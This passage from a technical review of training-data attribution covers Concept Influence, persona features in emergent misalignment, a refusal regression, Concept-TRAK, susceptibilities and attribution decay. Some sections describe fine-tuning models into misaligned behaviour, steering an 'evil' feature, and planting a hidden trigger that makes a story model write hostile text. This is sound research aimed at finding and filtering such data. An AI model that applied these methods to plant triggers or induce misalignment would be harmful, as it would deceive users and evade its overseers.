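Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers wrote to train chat assistants. Toxic messages make up about 2–3% of the whole collection. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score, on a 100-point scale, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The filtered training used far less data, but the safety gain was only 1.5 points. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence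 functions on the smallest subsets and better on subsets above 10% of the data.

### Sparse features as groups and as targets

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply features to trace, or they can help categorize the training data. In one analysis, Kowal and colleagues used an SAE to sort training examples by topic. The SAE came from Gemma, a different model from the one they had fine-tuned, so its features were labels for text, not parts of the model under study. For each feature, they added up the influence scores of all the examples that activated it.

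The test case was a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer was violent and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The top features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under ordinary influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality under Concept Influence. Removing whole groups of examples also changed the evil score more when the groups were chosen using Concept Influence.

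Kowal and colleagues report that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under ordinary influence functions. This figure means very little, because the two methods use different targets and a score's size depends on the scale of its target. The removal experiment is much better evidence.

In a smaller experiment, the team used features as the target of attribution. They fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then trained crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that can compare the features of different models, and looked for features that were new to the fine-tuned model. Ranking the training data by influence on those features separated the examples with the hidden trigger from the rest, with an average precision of 0.946 (chance would be 0.5).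 The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to find the features. They didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked examples, but they already knew the cause because they had planted it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) started from features and searched for related pretraining text. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared their SAE features with those of models fine-tuned on harmless advice in the same fields. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and safety became less active.

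To find out which features mattered, they added each feature's direction to the activations of the well-behaved models. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil", produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on the bad data. Features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning almost never had such an effect. How much a feature's activity had changed didn't predict how strongly it affected behavior.

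The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning did when a language model first turned the same content into pairs of instructions and responses.

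This result shows the difference between activating a component and changing it. The format of the text may explain much of the result. A web page teaches a model to continue a story about a villain, while an instruction with a harmful response teaches it to answer users harmfully. The vector filter also ranks text by activation, and it may have worked for Kowal and colleagues partly because their training examples were already prompts and replies.

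The experiment by Vetter and colleagues can't establish where the features came from. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the team searched a substitute. The features also existed before the fine-tuning, so the team tested whether the documents could strengthen them. Stories about villains may well have formed these features during pretraining, even if such stories have little effect on a finished chat model.

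### A regression that stands in for refusal

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends on more than one feature, so Habibi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts refusal from many features and attributed changes in its coefficients to training examples. They call the method Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose 75 SAE features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The matrix X holds the features' activations on a set of test prompts, one row per prompt, and Y holds the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". The coefficients come from ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients:

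W = U⁻¹ XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

A training example can change W in two ways. It can change how the model represents the test prompts (ΔX), or how likely the model is to refuse them (ΔY). To first order, the combined effect is

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ [ΔXᵀY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX)W] + U⁻¹ XᵀΔY

The team measured ΔX and ΔY by taking one gradient step on the example. The first term is the activation pathway and the second is the output pathway.

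Suppose there is one feature and two prompts, with activations of 2 and 1, log-probabilities of −12 and −14, and λ = 5. Then U is 10 and the coefficient is −38/10 = −3.8. A training example raises the first activation by 0.1 and both log-probabilities by 1. The activation pathway contributes

[0.1 × (−12) − 2 × (2 × 0.1) × (−3.8)] / 10 = +0.032

and the output pathway contributes (2 × 1 + 1 × 1)/10 = +0.3. The estimated change is +0.332, which agrees with refitting the regression to three decimal places.

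Habibi and colleagues applied this to 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For a feature that responds to questions about religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of example changed the activations by about the same amount, but the refusals raised the probability of refusing by more. Single examples also had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted the coefficient for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but it also shifted the coefficient for requests about ethnic groups in that direction.

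The method's main weakness is that it explains changes in a regression that captures only a small part of how the model decides whether to refuse. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing "comply" would have scored 68.0%. Its advantage was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it scored 63.9% against a baseline of 50%.

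The coefficients are also hard to interpret because the regression has no intercept. The log-probabilities were very low, with a cutoff between refusing and complying of around −28, and SAE activations are never negative, so the features need negative coefficients just to predict values in that range. A feature with an activation of 1 on every prompt would contain no information about refusal, but could get a coefficient of about −28 on its own. Habibi and colleagues read large negative coefficients on harm-related features as signs that the model fails to refuse those requests, but without separate evidence the coefficients may not show this. They do have such evidence for the feature about ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32% of the prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall.

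The overall influence score has the same problem. It is the dot product of ΔW and W, so it is positive when a training example pushes the coefficients further in their current direction. In the two-prompt case, training made both refusals more likely, but the score is 0.332 × (−3.8) = −1.26. An example that makes the model refuse more can therefore get a negative score. Adding an intercept should remove much of this effect.

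To validate the method, the team fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and on two reduced sets. An automatic rule based on influence scores removed 86 examples. For the other set, two of the authors reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected scores, and the team removed the 34 whose most affected features seemed unrelated to the request or moved the wrong way. A language model then judged the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

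| Training data | Correct decisions | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| 114 left by the automatic rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| 166 left after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points after human review is nine prompts out of 200, from a single seed. All 34 removed examples were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. A model trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse fewer harmless requests, whichever refusals are missing. Removing 34 random refusals would show whether the choice of examples mattered. Habibi and colleagues call the result preliminary and acknowledge that they need matched random removals, more seeds and separate test prompts. The automatic rule, which is the fairer test of the scores themselves,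 improved accuracy by only one prompt.

### Concepts in image generators

Park and colleagues use prompts to define concepts in Concept-TRAK, a method for diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. To trace Pikachu in a pencil drawing, they compare the model's denoising step for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its step for "pencil drawing". The difference serves as the direction for Pikachu, and influence scores estimate which training images pushed the model in that direction. This avoids fitting a probe, but the target is a difference between outputs and doesn't identify any part inside the model.

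The main test of Concept-TRAK used a generator trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. The researchers then generated red triangles and traced their shape and color separately. On average, 85% of the top ten training images Concept-TRAK found had the right property, compared with at most 50% for earlier methods. The two best earlier methods always found triangles but never red images. On photographs of faces, with one combination of three attributes left out of training, Concept-TRAK scored 97% and the best earlier method 67%.

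The comparison favors Concept-TRAK, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the earlier methods trace the whole image and cannot be directed at the property the researcher wants. The measure also counts any training image with the right property as correct. Sorting the images by color would get a perfect score for color without using the model, so the test shows that the method can isolate a concept but not that the model learned the concept from the top images. In a separate test of retrieving known example images, the concept-specific losses raised the success rate from 4% to about 34%. More stable noise sampling and scaling the gradients to equal length then raised it to 95.5%, so much of the improvement came from steps unrelated to concepts.

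## From single examples to whole parts of the training data

The studies of heads and concepts removed or repeated hundreds or thousands of examples at a time, but selected them using scores that each describe one example. To claim that a kind of text produced a component, a researcher has to estimate the effect of the whole group from those scores, and adding them up can give a badly wrong answer.

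### Two documents that teach the same fact

Suppose only two documents in a training set mention that Marta Kowalska owns a bakery, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. Let f be 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either document alone doesn't change f, because the model still learns the fact from the other. The two leave-one-out effects therefore add up to zero, but removing both documents lowers f by 1.

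The sum can also be too large. Suppose the model needs one document to learn the bakery's address and another to learn that the shop at that address closed. Let f be 1 if the model can work out that Kowalska's bakery closed, and 0 otherwise. Removing either document lowers f by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both lowers f by only 1.

A model with a single weight w shows how redundancy affects influence scores. Suppose two documents teach the model the same fact, and let f = w measure how well it knows that fact, with 1 meaning perfectly. Each document contributes a loss of ½(w − 1)², and the rest of the training data contributes 0.05w², which pulls the weight towards zero. We use the total loss instead of the average to avoid factors of N. The total loss is lowest at w = 0.952, where its curvature is 2.1 and the gradient of each document's loss is −0.048. Each document's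 influence score is therefore 0.048/2.1 = +0.023.

| Documents removed | Weight after retraining | True change in f | Change predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | | |
| One | 0.909 | −0.043 | −0.023 |
| Both | 0 | −0.952 | −0.045 |

The prediction for one document is about half the true change, which may be good enough for a ranking, but the prediction for both documents together is 21 times too small.

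### When the sum is a fair estimate

The usual estimate for a group G is the first-order sum:

change in f when G is removed ≈ −(1/N) Σ I(z, f), summed over the examples z in G

This follows from the derivation for one example, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. It is exact for a very small change in the weight of every example in the group. Removing the group completely also removes its contribution to the Hessian, which we can call H_G. If all the losses are quadratic, the weights move by exactly

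(H − H_G)⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ ∇L(z)

whereas the first-order sum uses H⁻¹. In the bakery example, removing both documents cuts the curvature from 2.1 to 0.1, which accounts for the factor of 21.

The sum is therefore a fair estimate if the group supplies a small share of the curvature in the directions that affect f, and if f is roughly linear over the distance the weights move. In a single direction, a group that supplies 10% of the curvature has an effect about 11% larger than the sum. If it supplies 90%, the effect is ten times the sum.

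A random 1% of the training data supplies about 1% of the curvature in most directions, so summing the influences of its individual examples should usually work. But researchers mostly care about groups of similar examples, such as all the LaTeX files or every statement of one fact. Such a group may supply nearly all the curvature in the directions that matter. Removing it could also change the course of training so that a different attention head takes over the function of the one being studied, which no correction to the Hessian at one checkpoint would capture.

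Another option is to estimate the group's effect directly. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, briefly trains the finished model further to approximate a model trained without the group. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it has the same weakness as every edit to a finished model, because removing what the model learned from a group is different from never having trained on it.

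### Susceptibilities

Instead of removing a group, a researcher can ask how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed a quantity from physics for this. A magnet's susceptibility is its response to a weak magnetic field. Here the "field" is a small change in the mix of training data:

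q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

where q is the ordinary training distribution, q′ is another one, such as computer code from GitHub, and h is the share that shifts from one to the other.

Many weight settings near the trained ones fit the data about equally well. Baker and colleagues assign each setting a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the loss on the ordinary data and nβ controls how strongly a low loss is favoured. Let φ be a number that describes the component, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over these settings. The **susceptibility** is the rate at which that average changes with the mix:

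χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Computing this doesn't require changing the mix. Shifting it by h multiplies the probability of each setting by about exp(−nβhΔL), where ΔL is the setting's loss on q′ minus its loss on q. Settings that do well on the new data become more probable, and the average of φ moves towards their values. To first order, this gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Suppose there are only two settings, both equally likely. The first has φ = 0.1 and ΔL = 0.5, and the second has φ = 0.3 and ΔL = 0.3. The covariance is −0.01, so χ is +0.01. With nβ = 30 and a shift of h = 0.1, the formula predicts that the average of φ rises by 30 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.03. In the exact calculation, the second setting becomes 1.8 times as likely as the first, and the average rises from 0.200 to 0.229.

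A real network has far too many settings to enumerate, so Baker and colleagues sample from those close to the checkpoint w*. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats a step of this form:

new w = w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε · random noise

This is the same kind of noisy sampling that Lee and colleagues used, and γ sets the strength of the pull back towards the checkpoint. The program then computes the covariance of φ and ΔL over the samples and averages it over several independent runs.

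For a component C, Baker and colleagues define φ as the rise in the model's overall loss when only C's weights change. Unlike the probes that Chen and colleagues used for heads, φ doesn't specify what a head is supposed to do, so a researcher has to infer the head's function from the kinds of text it responds to.

The same formula works for a single token if we replace ΔL with the loss on that token minus the average loss. We then subtract each head's mean. A negative result indicates that disturbing the head in ways that hurt the model also tends to make that token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

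The susceptibility to a whole distribution is exactly the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens. This holds only because susceptibilities describe infinitesimal changes, so, like the first-order sum, they would not capture the redundancy of the two bakery documents.

### Which heads the responses separated

Baker and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads, and no neuron layers. The model was small enough that earlier work had identified the function of many heads by disabling them. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and computed each head's response to each token. They used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in these responses.

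The first pattern was nearly the same for every head. It distinguished tokens that start words from tokens that end them, and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

The second pattern separated the known induction circuit (the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token) from all the other heads, including the six "multigram" heads in the second layer, which predict common short phrases. Repeated sequences drove the split in one direction and word endings in the other. A third pattern was related to closing brackets, but matched the known bracket heads less cleanly.

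This is a striking result for a method that started without a definition of induction. The split accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. A split that small could easily have been an accident of one model, but it appeared in all four training runs, each with a different seed. The labels came from the earlier work, though, and it's less clear how a researcher would interpret such a split in a model whose heads nobody had studied.

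Baker and colleagues also don't describe the most direct check, which would be to retrain the model on a slightly different mix of data and see whether the heads change as predicted. Their results show that, in the finished model, heads with different functions are sensitive to different text, which is weaker than showing which text formed them.

The main reported limitation is the quality of the sampling. Successive samples resemble one another, and researchers don't yet understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results. Every component also needs its own samples. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the earlier susceptibility results as limited to "very small language models".

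*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the method during the training of a network that learns how particles move. Early in training, giving more weight to states with many collisions would have raised the expected loss for the attention heads. Later, it would have lowered that loss. The effect changed sign as the network learned to resolve collisions. The same measure for the whole network stayed flat, so this change was detected by measuring the heads separately.

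### The same covariance for one example

Lee and colleagues followed influence through training with the Bayesian influence function, −Cov(L(z), φ), which is the same covariance with ΔL replaced by L(z), the loss on one example. Baker and colleagues show that the susceptibility becomes this formula when one new example is added with a small weight h and φ is the loss on a test example.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) recommends running several independent SGLD chains, usually discarding the first steps of each, and computing the covariance from the pooled samples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that sampling from all plausible weights is intractable for a large network, so practical versions sample near one checkpoint.

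If the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint, the sampled weights have covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹. If f and the loss on z are also close to straight lines over the sampled region, then

nβ · BIF(z, f) ≈ −∇f ᵀ (H + (γ/nβ) I)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the ordinary influence function with damping γ/nβ. The two differ when the loss has a more complicated shape, which sampling can capture but a Hessian can't. They also differ for the φ that Baker and colleagues chose. The training loss has zero gradient at a minimum, so an ordinary influence function would give every example a score of zero. The covariance is usually not zero, because it also depends on how the two losses curve.

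### A map of the corpus for social reasoning

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a real pretraining corpus support which abilities in OLMo3-7B, a model whose training data is public. Automatic classifiers sorted the web pages and PDFs into 24 topics, such as Literature, and 24 formats, such as Customer Support, which gives 576 bins. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar, an attribution method based on compressed gradients.

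The targets were the model's answers on four multiple-choice tests, not any internal component. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two, from a collection called MMLU, test knowledge of social science and of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A bin's score was the average over its documents, rescaled so that the 576 scores for each test have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

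| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA across bins | Score of Literature × Customer Support | Extra damage from unlearning high-scoring documents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | | +16.0 | +1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.9 | −0.26 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.8 | +0.20 |

Similar parts of the corpus helped with three of the four tests, and technical documentation was the most helpful format for all three. The exception was SocialIQA, for which customer support was the most helpful format and Literature × Customer Support was by far the most helpful bin. That bin contains short, conversational texts such as book-club questions and answers.

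That one bin accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores, because a score of 16 contributes 16² = 256 to a sum of squares that must equal 576. Recalculating from the published figures without it raises the three correlations with SocialIQA to between about 0.35 and 0.37. The project page gives correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among the other tests, but figure captions in the June preprint, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), give 0.53 as the lower end, which fits the team's other statistics better. SocialIQA would still stand out without the bin, but less sharply.

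The same problem affects the finding that the contrast between social and STEM tests is sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest difference for a topic was 0.91 for the reasoning tests (Literature, favouring SocialIQA) and 0.63 for the knowledge tests (Software Development, favouring STEM). But a topic's score is the average over 24 formats, and Literature's customer-support bin alone contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24 = 0.75 of the 0.91. The next largest difference for the reasoning tests, 0.67 for Travel, is hardly more than 0.63, and it favours the science test for no obvious reason.

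The team also scored the corpus for other social tests. Bins of documentation, legal notices and academic writing helped most consistently, and several of these also helped with science. So the pattern found for SocialIQA may not hold for social reasoning in general.

### The check by unlearning

To test the scores, the team used machine unlearning, which trains a model further to make it lose what it learned from chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they unlearned the highest-scoring documents in one run and random documents from the same topic in another, with three seeds. The last column of the table gives the median difference in accuracy lost. For SocialIQA, unlearning the highest-scoring documents clearly reduced accuracy more, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. For the two knowledge tests, the intervals included zero, and for ARC-Challenge,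 unlearning the random documents reduced accuracy slightly more.

This comparison supports the scores for SocialIQA, but it tests only whether high-scoring documents matter more than others on the same topic. Testing a map's main claim, that the right topics scored highest, would require comparing the damage from unlearning different topics.

Matlin and colleagues did this for three tests of understanding other people's intentions and feelings. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, more than any other topic, while unlearning science documents made almost no difference. But social life had only a middling influence score for these tests, and across the 24 topics, the ranking by influence was unrelated to the ranking by lost accuracy. The 24-point estimate is imprecise (the interval is 11 to 38), and some of these tests may be poor measures for the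 base model. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the influence map as a list of the topics that the model's performance depends on.

### What bins gain and what they impose

Matlin and colleagues used bins because scores for single documents are noisy. Averaging the 10,000 scores in a full bin makes the error 100 times smaller if the errors are independent. The smallest bin, Social Life × Documentation, has 436 documents, so its error should be almost five times that of a full bin. This reasoning is a good reason to expect stable averages, but it isn't a direct comparison between the stability of bins and documents.

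Averaging doesn't remove errors that the documents in a bin share. If the gradient approximation overstates the influence of very short texts, for instance, it will also overstate the average for every bin of such texts. Sampling more documents from the bin will make the average more precise, but it will still be too high.

The choice of bins also decides what the study can find:

- The classifiers were built for web pages, so the team left out code, mathematics, scientific preprints from arXiv and Wikipedia, about 13% of the documents. These are probably important for the STEM tests.
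- A bin in which half the documents help and half hurt can score zero, the same as a bin of irrelevant text.
- Equal samples and averages measure how much a typical document helps, and ignore how many such documents the model saw. Literature × Customer Support contains about 34,000 documents and ranks 564th of 576 by number of tokens. Academic writing on science and technology has 44 million documents, so it would contribute as much in total if each document had one 1,300th of the influence.

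Topic and format would probably be a poor way to divide the corpus for an induction head. The text that mattered most in the smallest Pythia model included XML, LaTeX, PHP and course listings, which are all repetitive but would fall into many different bins. Bins based on the share of repeated tokens, or on the distance between repeats, would suit the head better. The same calculation would still work with little change, using the gradient of the head's copying score instead of the gradient of a test answer.

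The whole study took about 37,000 GPU-hours. Results for two other models are still pending, so the map describes one model and one corpus.

### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model's outputs rarely depend on just a handful of training sequences. The distribution of influence scores was heavy-tailed, with the top scores roughly following a power law. A few sequences therefore had far more influence than a typical one, but the total influence was spread over a very large number of sequences.

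These two findings are compatible. If the k-th most influential of a million sequences had an influence of 1/√k (an exponent chosen for illustration), the first would have 1,000 times the influence of the last but only 0.05% of the total. The top ten would have 0.25%, and the top 1% about 10%. Someone who read only the top ten would see real outliers but miss almost all of the influence on the output. Influence on an induction head in the smallest Pythia model was more concentrated, with about half the positive total in the top tenth of the helpful sequences, but that tenth still contained tens of thousands of sequences.

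Later work suggests that the number of documents an answer relies on depends on the task. Matlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues in which answers that required knowledge relied on fewer documents than answers that required reasoning.

### Attribution decay in image generators

If influence is spread widely enough, no single example may make a noticeable difference. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by leaving out one unit of training data at a time. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They kept the random noise that starts the generation the same and recorded the largest change in the generated image, which they call the **counterfactual radius**. A small radius means that no single unit was responsible for the image.

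Retraining for every unit would have taken far too much computation, so they used a design from their 2024 preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They trained several models on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions. With four models and each unit assigned to a different pair, there are six possible pairs, so the scheme can handle six units. To omit the unit that went to models 1 and 2, one drops those two models. Every other unit went to at least one of models 3 and 4, so between them the remaining models were trained on everything except the omitted unit. The number of combinations grows very fast as models are added. With 20 models and ten per unit, there are 184,756, enough for the largest training set in the study.

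Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, faces and paintings. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, an effect they call attribution decay. The power law fit well when they compared pixels (R² = 0.85) and less well when they compared images by their content (R² = 0.59). The decay also appeared when they looked only at people or only at artists.

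The radius fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images, even when each omission removed about 1% of the data. To keep that share constant, they divided the handwritten digits into 96 units, whatever the size of the set. The fall is therefore not just due to one image being a smaller share of a larger set.

Another concern is that averaging several models might make the images unusually stable. They therefore also retrained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch, leaving out each image in turn from sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the decay is real, although the retraining covers only a small part of the main experiment's range.

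Resemblance also became a worse guide to origin. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Omitting all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an image to one training unit is "practically impossible" for current commercial models, which train on up to about a billion images. That is a large extrapolation from 162,770 images. They acknowledge that large models are an exception when they produce near-copies of training images, which happens at a rate of about one in a million. Images that didn't depend on any single unit were also rare in their own experiment. When they restricted pixels to black or white, so that an exact match was possible, 14 of 3,731 images had a radius of zero.

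Their explanation is that large training sets contain the same useful features many times, as in the bakery example but with thousands of documents instead of two. They haven't tested this directly. If the explanation is right, removing duplicates should make outputs easier to attribute, and other kinds of models should show the same decay.

### Redundancy and components

The experiments measured changes in images and didn't examine any components. That would have been difficult, because an ensemble of separately trained models has no single head or neuron whose strength one could track as units are left out.

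The proposed explanation may still apply to components that perform very general functions. Copying helps with prediction in nearly every long document, and an induction head still formed when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the sequences in its formation window. The effect of any single document on such a head should shrink as the corpus grows. This may not hold for a sparse feature that responds to one rare phrase, because even a large corpus may contain only a few documents that use the phrase.

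Attribution decay also doesn't imply that influence scores are wrong, because a method could rank every document correctly even if removing the top one had no measurable effect. It may still be possible to trace a component to a kind of text. Dai and Gifford say their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and note that most attribution methods look successful because researchers test them by removing large amounts of influential data at once.

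The experiment with 96 units suggests that making the group larger isn't enough. Those units were random, so the other 95 always contained the same kinds of digits. Similarly, a random half of a text corpus still contains plenty of LaTeX. To find out whether a component depends on LaTeX, researchers would have to remove nearly all the LaTeX, along with any other text that teaches the same thing.
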